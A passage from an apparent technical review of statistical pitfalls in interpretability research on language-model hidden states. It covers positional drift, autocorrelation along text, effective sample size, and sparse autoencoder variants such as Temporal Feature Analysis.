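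Trained rotary models behave similarly. Dong and colleagues computed position averages from 32,000 texts for several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages, but by layer 7 all positions did. Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B showed the same first-layer pattern. In a version of TinyLlama where each token could attend only to the 512 tokens before it, the number of distinct averages grew by 512 with every layer, as if position information spread from the start of the text.

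To test whether the first tokens are the source, Dong and colleagues removed the positional component from the values that tokens 1 to 4 pass on through attention. In the rotary TinyLlama, the averages beyond position 256 then had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the original ones, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6 to over 1,000. Doing the same to tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99. Deleting the values of the first four tokens entirely gave a similarity of 0.84 and a perplexity of 12, so losing the first tokens seems to harm the model less than making them resemble ordinary ones. Removing only the positional component from the first four tokens lowered the similarity to 0.21 in Llama-3-8B but only to 0.74 in Qwen1.5-7B.

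*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces position in the attention patterns of rotary models to two sources. One is the causal mask, because the sum that normalises attention weights has more terms at later positions. The other is the first token, whose hidden state develops from layer to layer without input from any other token. Later tokens attend to it. Many models automatically place the same start marker there, so this signal is identical in every text. Replacing the marker's vector before running the model removed 40% of the first token's contribution at early positions.

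Models without a causal mask lack the first of these sources. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trains probes to predict position from the hidden states of BERT-style models. In models with added position vectors, the probes explained 82% to 99% of the variance in position in layers 0 to 4. In models with rotary encoding, they explained at most 32% in any layer.

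### Position latents in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder receives hidden states without position labels, but some of its latents (dictionary directions) still follow position. In GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active latents at layer 8 were the same across dictionaries trained in different ways. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active toward the end of the text. The other was active on about 35% and, excluding the first token, became more active toward the beginning. The third most frequent latent activated most strongly on the first token.

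Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, searched systematically for such latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using the public Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer. For each latent active on more than 10% of tokens, they projected the hidden states of 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto the latent's direction. They then computed the projection's rank correlation with the token's distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They counted a latent as a position latent if any of these three correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

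Latents that track the start of the text appeared throughout the model, while those that track paragraphs and sentences were prominent before layer 10. A paragraph latent did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers inserted for formatting, which suggests it tracks real paragraph breaks. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because full stops and newlines often occur together.

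Dependence between tokens has little effect on this search, because Sun and colleagues used a threshold on the size of the correlation, and 5,000 texts are plenty to estimate that. A significance test on five million tokens would have flagged trivial correlations. However, the number of latents overstates the number of directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so a direction that runs from "early" to "late" needs two latents pointing opposite ways. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens came in such pairs.

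### A correlation created by pooling

Take two units, meaning two coordinates of the hidden state, whose averages both rise by 10 over 1,000 positions. Each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. At any single position, the two units are uncorrelated across texts. When an analyst pools all positions, the law of total covariance applies:

> pooled covariance = average covariance within positions + covariance of the position averages

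The first term is 0. In the second, both averages follow the same line from 0 to 10, and evenly spaced numbers over that range have a variance of 10²/12, or about 8.33. Each unit's pooled variance is this amount plus 1 for the noise, so

> pooled correlation = 8.33 / (8.33 + 1) ≈ 0.89

If one unit rises while the other falls, the pooled correlation is −0.89. Weaker drift produces a weaker correlation. When both units drift in the same direction, it is 0.68 for a drift of 5, 0.25 for a drift of 2 and 0.08 for a drift of 1. Pooling can also reverse the sign of a correlation. Two units with a correlation of −0.9 at every position have a pooled correlation of about +0.80 if both drift by 10 in the same direction.

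Even a correlation of 0.08 can have a large effect on principal component analysis when many units share it. The analysis looks for the directions along which data vary most. With 100 units that all drift by 1 and have independent noise, the direction that adds them up has a variance of 9.3, while every direction perpendicular to it has a variance of 1. The leading component is then almost purely a measure of position.

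Text length has a similar effect on comparisons between collections. A unit that rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 1,000 positions averages about 0.5 in texts of 100 tokens and about 5 in texts of 1,000, even if the two collections have identical distributions at every position they share. A classifier could use this difference to tell the collections apart.

### Subtracting the average at each position

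A common repair is to subtract from each hidden state the average at its position, μ + pos(t). In the example of the two drifting units, this takes the pooled correlation from 0.89 to 0. In the table of two texts, it leaves

| | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| text B | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Every position now has an average of zero. (The two rows mirror each other only because there are two texts. Subtracting averages computed from the same C texts creates a correlation of −1/(C − 1) between texts, which is negligible for 1,000 of them.)

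Centring leaves the text component unchanged, so the values within each text are still alike. It can even make the naive standard error of the overall average more misleading. That average is uncertain because texts differ from one another, and centring doesn't change how much they differ. But it lowers the variance of the rows, here from 10.67 to 4.67, so the naive standard error, which is computed from the rows, shrinks by about a third while the true one stays the same.

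The spread also still changes with position, from 3 to 1 in the table. This can make independent units look related. Suppose that two independent units both have a variance of 9 in the first half of every text and 1 in the second half. Their pooled correlation is 0, but their squares correlate at about 0.16, because both units tend to be far from 0 in the first half. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation at each position removes this correlation. It doesn't equalise the number of dimensions that hidden states fill, which Lubana and colleagues found to grow along the text.

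Subtracting the average hidden state at each position also doesn't remove information about position within a sentence or paragraph. Paragraphs begin at different positions in different texts, so the average at position 200 mixes paragraph openings, middles and ends. The sentence and paragraph latents in Gemma 2 would still vary after centring.

Centring can also remove too much, because a position average includes any content that tends to occur at that position. Suppose that 80% of the letters in a collection open with a greeting, and that a unit is 1 for a greeting and 0 otherwise. Its average at the opening is 0.8. After centring, its value is 0.2 for a letter with a greeting and −0.8 for a letter without one, so it is now largest in magnitude when the greeting is missing. The same can happen to endings if all texts have the same length. If lengths vary, endings fall at different positions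 and are mostly unaffected, but only long texts reach position 900, so the average there also reflects what long texts tend to be about.

Running the model on random tokens helps separate the two influences, since random tokens have no openings or endings. Song and Zhong did this with BLOOM and found a positional component with a similar smooth shape, which must come from the model. A less artificial control uses windows that start at random points in documents, which spreads openings and endings over all positions. If the position averages from these windows match those from whole documents, centring removes little content. If they differ, the analyst can subtract the window averages instead, provided that the windows and the documents contain the same kind of text.

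Analysts with only a few texts can reduce the noise in the averages by smoothing them over neighbouring positions, except at the first few positions, where the averages change abruptly. Analysts with many texts can also avoid centring by computing a correlation separately at each of several positions and then comparing or averaging the results. This needs many texts because each correlation uses only one row per text. The estimates at different positions still depend on each other because they come from the same texts.

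## Correlation between hidden states along a text

Centring at each position removes the drift in the average, but two hidden states from the same text are still more alike than two from different texts. The effect on an average depends on how quickly this similarity fades with the distance between tokens. A long text contains many nearly independent stretches if the similarity disappears within five tokens, but it may provide little more information than a short text if the similarity lasts from the first token to the last.

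### The autocorrelation of a layer

Cagnetta and Acevedo measure this fading with an autocorrelation function. They subtract from each hidden state the average at its position, then divide by the root-mean-square length of the centred vectors at that position. If φ_t is the result at position t and T is the last position, the autocorrelation at lag τ is

> c(τ) = average over texts of φ_(T−τ) · φ_T

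c(τ) is 1 at lag 0, and 0 at any lag where the two hidden states are independent. The positional component can't raise it because the position averages have been removed. The dot product sums over coordinates, so if each coordinate has the same variance at both positions, c(τ) is the average of the coordinates' separate correlations, weighted by their variances.

Chance alone produces small non-zero correlations. Their typical size is about 1/√(rP) for P texts and hidden states that spread evenly over r directions. With 500 texts and 100 directions, that is 0.0045, so a few hundred texts are enough to detect a correlation of 0.02.

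### A grammar with known hidden symbols

Cagnetta and Acevedo first applied the measure to the small transformer they trained on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. The grammar has 32 symbols per level, and each symbol has eight rules, each of which replaces it with a pair of symbols one level down.

These tokens are correlated before any model processes them. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) shows that two tokens of such a sentence are related only through the lowest symbol that generated both. Each extra level between that symbol and the tokens adds random choices of rule, which divides the typical correlation by the number of rules, here eight. The last token's correlation with earlier ones therefore falls in steps. Its typical size is an eighth of the lag 1 value at lags 2 and 3, and a sixty-fourth of it at lags 4 to 7.

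The hidden states also have steps, for a related reason. The model never receives token 32, which it has to predict, so the measurement starts from position 31. There, layer 4 still represents the symbols that generated three completed blocks of tokens: 29–30, 25–28 and 17–24. Causal masking prevents the model from fully identifying a block's symbol before the block ends. Going back from position 31, the shared symbols therefore drop out one at a time:

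| lag | positions | blocks also represented at position 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 29–30, 25–28, 17–24 |
| 2–3 | 28–29 | 25–28, 17–24 |
| 4–7 | 24–27 | 17–24 |
| 8 or more | up to 23 | none |

The measured autocorrelation of layer 4 drops at these boundaries, by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

To check the explanation, Cagnetta and Acevedo used regression to write the hidden state at each position as a sum of contributions, or codes, from the 63 symbols in the tree, including the tokens. They calculated the autocorrelation that these codes would produce. The regression treats each position separately, so it doesn't force the calculated curve to match the measured one. The codes account for 55% to 95% of the layer-4 autocorrelation.

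The match is best at lags 4 to 7, where the symbol for block 17–24 alone accounts for 74% to 83% of the correlation. At lags 1 to 3, the three completed blocks account for only 32% to 52%, and the symbols of blocks still in progress add 14% to 19%. Most of the remainder comes from parts of the hidden state that depend on combinations of symbols, which a sum of separate codes can't represent. The persistence of symbols explains where the steps fall better than it explains the height of the curve at short lags. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

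In the experiment, training largely removed the correlation found in untrained networks. In the simplified untrained layer, the covariance between two attention outputs was s²/n, which depends only on the later position n. The experiment fixed that position near the end of the text, so the autocorrelation before training should not vary with lag. It was the same at almost every lag, with a value that rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. As the model learned larger and larger blocks, the steps formed outward from the shortest lags. After training, the autocorrelation of layer 1 was indistinguishable from noise beyond lag 5.

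The correlation extended further along the text with depth only up to layer 3, which had the full set of steps. Layer 4 had the same steps at a quarter to half the height. Layer 5, which mostly represents upcoming tokens, had a negative autocorrelation at lag 1.

### Five pretrained models

Cagnetta and Acevedo then measured Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, a small research model. They used 500 samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 500 from The Pile, a broad mixture of English text. They clipped extreme coordinates so that a few very large values would not dominate. Without clipping, Gemma 2 9B gave nearly the same curves.

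In all five models, deeper layers had higher autocorrelations at any given lag, though the order was less consistent in Pythia-160M. In the shallowest layers, the correlation faded within a few tokens. In the deepest, it fell to a plateau that lasted across the whole text.

A plateau could mean that the correlation decays very slowly, or that all tokens of a text share a constant component. To tell these apart, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the rows within each text. Let m be the average of a text's T centred hidden states, and δ_t what remains of the hidden state at position t after subtracting m. After shuffling, any two positions are equally likely to hold any two of the text's hidden states, so the expected dot product at every lag is

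> |m|² − (average of |δ_t|²) / (T − 1)

The second term is tiny for long texts, so the shuffled curve is flat, at a height set by how far the text averages lie from the overall average. This height is the intraclass correlation rho, computed for whole vectors instead of single numbers.

In Gemma 2 2B, the shuffled curves were flat, as expected, and the plateau rose with depth. In the unshuffled data, subtracting m from every hidden state removed the plateau. After this subtraction, the sum of the autocorrelation over lags grew only through the first half of the network, then roughly levelled off. So the long tail grows in the deepest layers because of a text-wide component. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that this component may carry real information, such as the topic, rather than being an artefact.

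Subtracting a text's own average makes the remaining vectors add up to zero, so positive correlations at some lags must be offset by negative ones at others. The corrected curve can still show how fast local correlation fades, but not how precise an average over the text would be.

Autocorrelation also doesn't show whether hidden states are correlated because of attention or because of shared content. Separating the two requires changing tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo cite a 2023 experiment by Skrill and Norman-Haignere that did this. A token's influence fell exponentially with distance in early layers and more slowly, as a power law, in deeper ones.

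### How long dictionary features stay active

Real text has no known grammar tree, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoder latents as stand-ins for hidden symbols. They defined a latent's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens on which it stays active, and calculated it for the 1,000 most frequently active latents in each layer.

A latent that is active more often has longer runs of consecutive active tokens by chance. If a latent is active on each token independently with probability f, its runs average 1/(1 − f) tokens. For the latents in Gemma 2 2B, f averaged 0.03 to 0.07, which gives at most about 1.1 tokens. The measured average rose from 1.1 tokens at layer 0 to 1.8 in deeper layers. When the tokens were shuffled within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at every layer, so the growth with depth depends on token order.

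Even a persistence of 1.8 tokens is short. Some latents stay active for tens of tokens, but the typical one switches on and off almost from one word to the next. The definition somewhat understates persistence, because a latent that drops just below its threshold for one token counts as having stopped. Ignoring gaps of one token raised the average persistence by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer.

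Across the layers of a model, average persistence correlated with the summed autocorrelation at 0.59 to 0.92. Removing the text-wide component raised the correlation in every model except Gemma 2 9B, where it fell from about 0.60 to 0.54. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate even if nothing else connects them, and the layers of one network aren't independent datapoints either.

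A more direct test removes latents from the hidden states. Cagnetta and Acevedo took 500 of the longest runs in the deepest layer for which a dictionary was available. For each run, they removed the latent's direction from every hidden state except the last, and recomputed the dot products with the last one. The results for The Pile, as a percentage of the original autocorrelation, were:

| model | one persistent latent | three persistent latents | all active latents | non-persistent control | one latent, compared with the token after the run |
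|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9 | −7.5 | −58.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2 | −6.2 | −53.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2 | −18.0 | −43.7 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.4 | −5.6 | −68.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8 | −20.3 | −65.8 | −0.2 | −4.2 |

A drop of 3% to 12% is large for one direction among thousands. The control latent, which was active at the start of the run but didn't stay active, made almost no difference.

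The control is less demanding than it seems. Removing a unit direction d from φ_t changes its dot product with φ_e, the last hidden state of the run, by −(φ_t · d)(φ_e · d). Removing a direction that is nearly absent from φ_e therefore can't change the result much, however important that direction was earlier. The control latents were also weaker. In Gemma 2 9B, removing one took away a median of 0.29% of the hidden state's squared length, against 1.2% for a persistent latent. The model was not run again after the removal, so the experiment measures how much of the similarity lies along a direction, not what the model does with that direction.

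In the last column, more than half of the effect remained in Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B when the comparison used the next token, where the latent was no longer active. The direction seems to carry shared signal beyond the run, which a count of active tokens does not measure. Similarly, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* fitted weights for how a latent's earlier activity affects later tokens and found that they were mostly positive across lags.

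### Correlation that changes with position

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured correlations in their pretrained models backwards from the last token. The resulting curve describes the whole text only if the correlation at a given lag is the same at every position. Lubana and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B by computing the cosine similarity between the hidden states of tokens at evenly spaced positions and those of tokens 5 to 20 places earlier. The similarity at a given lag differed noticeably between positions.

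For comparison, they built a stationary surrogate by replacing each similarity with the average at its lag over all positions. The surrogate is constant along the text by construction, so it shows what stationary data would look like but adds no evidence. Cosine similarity also depends on the average hidden state, so some of the variation may come from the positional component rather than a change in correlation, but the hidden states aren't stationary in either case.

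Their finding that hidden states fill more dimensions later in a text isn't affected by dependence between hidden states from the same text, because each estimate uses only one hidden state per text. For this measurement, they made the surrogate by shuffling the hidden states within each text, so that every position had the same mixture of early and late ones. The estimate then became almost constant across positions. Shuffling doesn't change each text's average, so this surrogate still contains the text-wide component.

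### What 500 earlier tokens explain

Lubana and colleagues captured up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state by projecting it onto the 500 before it, but part of that is due to chance. If hidden states have D coordinates and vary equally in all directions, the span of 500 unrelated vectors contains on average 500/D of the variance. That is 22% for Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 coordinates, and 12% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096.

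The chance share is much larger when the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If hidden states varied in only 400 directions, almost any 500 of them would span the whole space and explain 100% of the variance, even if they came from unrelated texts. If 200 of 2,304 directions shared 80% of the variance equally and the others shared the rest, random-matrix theory predicts that 500 unrelated hidden states would explain about 74%. An explained share of 80% therefore means little without a baseline. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline beside their curves, and the gap between the curves and the baseline is more informative than the 80% itself. A useful baseline is a projection onto 500 hidden states from other texts at the same positions.

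A projection also differs from a prediction, because it uses the target vector to compute its 500 coefficients, whereas a predictor has to compute them from the context alone. Lubana and colleagues train such a predictor in a method they call Temporal Feature Analysis. A large projected share doesn't imply a high autocorrelation either, since a vector can be a combination of 500 earlier vectors without closely resembling any of them.

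### From autocorrelation to effective sample size

The autocorrelation of a single coordinate determines how precisely a text's average estimates the overall mean. Let the coordinate have variance V at every position and correlation rho(k) at lag k. A text of T tokens contains T − k pairs at lag k, and each pair appears twice when the sum of the T values is squared. Dividing by T² gives

> variance of the text's average = (V/T) · [1 + 2 · sum over k of (1 − k/T) · rho(k)]

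where k runs from 1 to T − 1. For independent tokens the bracket is 1, so

> effective sample size = T / [1 + 2 · sum over k of (1 − k/T) · rho(k)]

If rho(k) is the same at every lag, the bracket becomes 1 + (T − 1) rho, the design effect from the opening section. The new formula also applies when the correlation decreases as the lag grows.

Suppose first that rho(k) = 0.9^k, so the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and 0.005 between tokens 50 apart. For 1,000 tokens, the sum is 9 − 90/1,000 = 8.91. The bracket is then 18.82, and the text is equivalent to about 53 independent tokens.

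Suppose every pair of tokens in the 1,000-token text correlates at 0.1. Neighbouring tokens are then far less correlated than before, but the bracket is 1 + 999 · 0.1 = 100.9, so the text counts as only 9.9 independent tokens. At this correlation, a text of any length counts as fewer than 10.

Real hidden states in deep layers combine the two patterns. With rho(k) = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9^k, the correlation starts high and falls to a plateau of 0.1:

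| tokens in the text | fading correlation | constant 0.1 | fading to a plateau of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 527 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

This formula requires the text-wide component to stay in the data, but standard time-series routines remove it by first subtracting the series' own mean. In the constant case, a routine that also stops after a few dozen lags would give almost no correlation and an effective sample size of about 1,000 tokens instead of 10.

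A simpler method needs no autocorrelation curve. The analyst averages the coordinate within each text, computes the variance of these averages across texts, and divides V by that variance. In the plateau example with 1,000 tokens, the text averages would have a variance of about 0.117V, which gives 8.6 again. If the texts have equal length, this method also works when the correlation changes with position, provided V is the average variance over positions. As with the naive standard error in the previous section, the analyst must first remove from V the variance due to differences between the position averages.

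### More texts or longer texts

How an analyst divides a million tokens into texts hardly matters if the correlation between hidden states fades to zero with distance. Ten thousand texts of 100 tokens are then equivalent to about 58,000 independent tokens, and a hundred texts of 10,000 tokens to about 53,000. If the correlation instead levels off at 0.1, the first collection is equivalent to about 39,000 independent tokens and the second to about 980.

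Lengthening a text helps much less once the plateau contributes more to the bracket than everything else combined. In the plateau example, a text reaches half of its maximum worth at about 160 tokens, and most of the gain after that has to come from new texts. With a plateau of 0.01, that point moves to about 1,900 tokens. In the shallow layers of the pretrained models, where correlation fades within a few tokens, extra length remains useful up to a higher token count than in the deep layers.

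Short texts contain only early positions, so an analyst who needs late positions can run long texts through the model and keep a few widely spaced tokens from each. In the plateau example, 20 tokens spaced 50 apart give as much information about the mean as 6.9 independent tokens, compared with 8.6 for all 1,000. Storing a fiftieth of the rows therefore keeps 80% of the information and leaves space for more texts.

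### Directions, variances and comparisons within a text

Cagnetta and Acevedo's c(τ) can't simply replace rho(k) in the formula, because it averages over all directions. For example, suppose 100 coordinates have equal variance, with one constant within each text and the other 99 independent from token to token. Then c(τ) is 0.01 at every nonzero lag, and the formula gives a text of 1,000 tokens an effective sample size of 91. The correct effective sample size is 1 for the average of the constant coordinate and 1,000 for the average of each of the others. An analyst interested in a particular direction should compute the autocorrelation along it.

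The average over directions can also miss dependence altogether. Suppose a model records whether a text is formal or informal along one direction at odd positions and along a perpendicular direction at even positions. Each hidden state then determines the next, yet their dot product is zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo note this limit and propose comparing c(τ) with the full matrix of covariances between the coordinates at two positions, which would reveal the change of direction.

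Effective sample size also depends on the statistic being estimated. For normally distributed values with a known mean, the correlation between squared deviations is rho(k)², so dependence affects estimates of a variance less than estimates of a mean. With rho(k) = 0.9^k, a text of 1,000 tokens is equivalent to about 105 independent tokens for estimating a variance, twice as many as for a mean. With a constant correlation of 0.1, it is equivalent to 91 for a variance and 9.9 for a mean.

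Dependence between tokens can make comparisons within a text more precise. Suppose an analyst compares the average hidden state of 500 nouns with that of 500 verbs from the same text, along one direction, and every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.1. Anything the text adds equally to every token cancels in the difference. The true standard error of the difference is then about 5% smaller than the one calculated for independent tokens, whereas the standard error of the text's overall average is ten times larger. Correlation that fades with distance cancels in the same way only if nouns and verbs alternate closely. It mostly doesn't cancel if the analyst compares the first half of the text with the second, because most tokens in one half are far from those in the other. With rho(k) = 0.9^k, the average of each half of a 1,000-token text is about as uncertain as an average of 27 independent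 tokens, and the difference between the halves is about as uncertain as the difference between two such averages.

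## Sparse autoencoders trained on shuffled tokens

The effective sample size measures how dependence between datapoints affects the precision of an average. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a dictionary of directions, and a design effect can't show whether those directions are the right ones. Ordinary SAE training ignores the order of a text both by shuffling the tokens and by using a loss that treats each token separately. The loss matters more than the shuffling, because leaving the tokens in order would not change the training objective.

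### The objective and the sparsity rule

An SAE's encoder multiplies the hidden state x_t by a learned matrix, adds a bias and applies a sparsity rule σ. The result is a code z_t, a list with one number per latent, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to these numbers:

> z_t = σ(W_enc x_t + b_enc), reconstruction x̂_t = W_dec z_t + b_dec

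Training looks for the matrices and biases that minimise the average over tokens of

> |x_t − x̂_t|² + λ R(z_t)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R is usually the sum of the numbers in the code, and λ is the weight on R.

The sparsity rule varies between designs. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and relies on the penalty for any further sparsity. TopK keeps the k largest numbers at each token. BatchTopK keeps the k · B largest numbers in a batch of B tokens, so one token may have 35 active latents and another 5. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch ranking. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* both use BatchTopK with about 16,000 latents and a budget of 20 active latents per token.

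### What shuffling changes

Developers usually collect the hidden states of one layer in a buffer, shuffle it, draw batches from it and refill it as it empties. With a ReLU or TopK activation, each term of the loss depends on only one hidden state. The order of the hidden states therefore changes neither a dictionary's total loss over the dataset nor which dictionary has the lowest loss. Shuffling only changes how training proceeds, because each step on a mixed batch is less noisy.

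Comparing methods at equal token counts can hide this difference. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained every method on about 2,048 tokens per step. Ordinary SAEs received shuffled single tokens, while methods that need whole sequences received eight stretches of 256 tokens, which made their training steps noisier.

BatchTopK is a partial exception, because a token's active latents depend on which other tokens are in its batch. The total number of active latents per batch is fixed, so if a passage's own tokens fill the batch, they must share that total. Shuffling mixes them with tokens from passages that need fewer latents, which leaves more for the passage that needs many.

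Shuffling adds no information, so it can't help an SAE distinguish variables that always occur together. If the only three texts on beekeeping in a collection are forum posts, the data can't separate beekeeping from forum style, so a latent may combine the two, and fixing this requires more texts on beekeeping.

### From a penalty to a prior

Lubana and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that the penalty acts as the independent prior described in the opening section. The probability of the codes given the hidden states is proportional to the probability of the hidden states given the codes, times the prior probability of the codes. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the most probable codes minimise that sum. If reconstruction errors are normally distributed with the same variance in every coordinate, the first term is the squared error, up to a constant and a scale.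 The penalty then corresponds to minus the logarithm of the prior. Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

> P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ R(z_1)) · exp(−λ R(z_2)) · … · exp(−λ R(z_T))

A small example shows how this prior could affect a dictionary. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a topic direction, which is constant through a text, and a word direction, which differs from one token to the next. All directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with separate latents for topics and words has two active latents of strength 1 on each token, so the total penalty for a 100-token text is 200 (before multiplying by λ). A dictionary with one latent for each pairing of a topic with a word has a single active latent of strength √2 on each token, for a total of 141.

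Both dictionaries reconstruct every hidden state perfectly. The paired one has the lower loss, although none of its latents stays active throughout the text. Suppose the penalty instead counts only the increases in a latent's strength from one token to the next. The topic latent then adds 1 for the whole text, so the separate dictionary's total falls to 101, while the paired dictionary's stays at 141. A penalty that links tokens can therefore favor the separate dictionary.

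However, with 50 topics and 1,000 words, the paired dictionary needs 50,000 latents, while the separate one needs only 1,050. So an SAE with a limited dictionary may learn separate topic latents even with the ordinary penalty.

The prior also doesn't account for hidden states filling more dimensions later in a text. How much this matters depends on the sparsity rule. TopK forces exactly k latents to be active at every position, while ReLU and BatchTopK allow more active latents at later positions if they improve the reconstruction enough. Plotting the number of active latents against position would show whether it grows.

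Lubana and colleagues also prove that if the hidden states in a small neighbourhood vary in more than K directions, an accurate SAE with a budget of K active latents has to use different sets of latents within that neighbourhood. Each set can only reproduce points in a flat region with K dimensions. Two nearly identical hidden states can then have different active latents, which Lubana and colleagues call support switching. They suggest that it may cause feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a broad one.

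The result is about the shape of the data, so it would also hold for independent hidden states. Dependence between hidden states is relevant only to the claim that context adds dimensions. The result implies support switching only where those added dimensions outnumber the active latents.

### Dependent codes under an independent prior

Even with this prior, the fitted codes can be dependent. Suppose there is a single latent, and a hidden state's component along its direction is 3. With λ = 1, the code that minimises (3 − z)² + z is 2.5. If the component stays at 3 for a whole text, the code stays at 2.5. The penalty shrinks the code but doesn't make it independent of the next token's code. The encoder applies the same function to every hidden state, so dependent hidden states usually have dependent codes. We can't conclude from the algebra alone that ordinary SAEs lose anything.

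*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found, with ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, that the signal along a latent's direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control. The control joined sentences from different documents, which preserves word order within sentences but removes their shared subject. The signal faded roughly as a power of the distance in tokens, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in spliced ones. With these exponents, the signal at 64 tokens is about 26% of its value at one token in natural documents, and 2% to 3% in spliced ones.

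Those figures describe the hidden states along the learned directions. To test whether the codes had missed some of this signal, the same study added a weighted copy of an earlier token's code to each ordinary SAE reconstruction, with one fitted weight per latent. On held-out documents, the previous token's code removed about 0.4% of the remaining error in Gemma 2 2B, and 0.6% to 0.9% in Pythia-160M. Codes from the spliced texts removed none. The gain is real but tiny, though a correction that mixed latents freely might recover more. If the factorised prior does harm, it probably affects how the codes are organised more than what they reconstruct.

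### Temporal Feature Analysis

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each hidden state into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel part:

> x_t = x_p,t + x_n,t

It first computes a dense code for every token. An attention step compares the current token's code with those of earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of the earlier ones, which gives the predictable code. The method decodes this, subtracts the result from the hidden state and encodes the remainder with an ordinary sparsity rule, which gives the novel code. Both codes use the same dictionary, but only the novel one has to be sparse. (The predictable part isn't strictly a forecast, because the attention weights depend on the current hidden state. Its content comes only from earlier tokens.)

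Lubana and colleagues trained this model and three ordinary SAEs on 1 billion hidden states from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. To see what the codes represent, they used a Fourier transform to split the hidden states of each sequence into a slowly and a quickly changing half, with equal energy in each. They then measured whether the same pairs of tokens were similar in the codes and in each half, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern:

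| | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reconstruction error, stories | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.139 |
| reconstruction error, web text | 0.19 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| reconstruction error, computer code | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.152 |
| similarity to slow half | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.75 predictable, 0.19 novel |
| similarity to fast half | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.18 predictable, 0.75 novel |

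The reconstruction errors are similar, but the method separates slow from fast signal much more cleanly. The ordinary codes mix the two, with more fast signal than slow.

The 0.75 is partly a result of the design, because the predictable code is an average of earlier codes and averaging over neighbours smooths almost any signal. A useful baseline would apply a similar average to the codes of an ordinary SAE.

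The same doubt affects some of the other tests. In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable codes were more similar within an event than across events, but the tokens of an event are also close together. In another test, the model read a random walk over a small graph with a word at each node. A plot of the predictable codes recovered the graph much better than a plot of the ordinary codes. Neighbouring nodes follow each other in such a walk, so averaging would also make their codes similar. Editing the hidden state provides stronger evidence. Replacing it with the predictable representation of another node changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implied for 4 of 9 nodes, and none of the other codes had this effect.

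The predictable part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length, but on its own it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the novel part. A large vector that hardly varies would produce such figures. Some of the predictable part may be the overall average hidden state, which any average of earlier tokens contains.

Autoencoders with equal error can differ in sparsity. When *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* retrained the method on Gemma 2 2B, the full code had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token, compared with about 20 for an ordinary SAE. The attention step added about 1.07 billion parameters, which made the model roughly 15 times as large as an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 2B and 43 times as large for Pythia-160M.

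Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method still assumes the novel codes are i.i.d., and that this need not be true. The amount of novelty depends on a token's position and on the structure of the text. The first token has no predecessors, so its entire hidden state is novel, while a token in the middle of a stock phrase may add very little. New information can also come in clusters, for instance when a paragraph changes the subject.

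Training is sometimes unstable. The novel part can learn to reconstruct everything by itself, which makes the predictable part useless. This often happened with Llama models until Lubana and colleagues switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deeper Llama layer, the novel part took over much of the reconstruction, and they suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit deep layers better. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding that correlation along the text is strongest in the deepest layers. If the novel part does most of the reconstruction after training, that doesn't by itself show that the context has stopped mattering.

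### Temporal sparse autoencoders

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the loss. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level information, such as the subject, and leaves the other 80% for details of the token. The loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the hidden state both from the high-level latents alone and from the whole dictionary.

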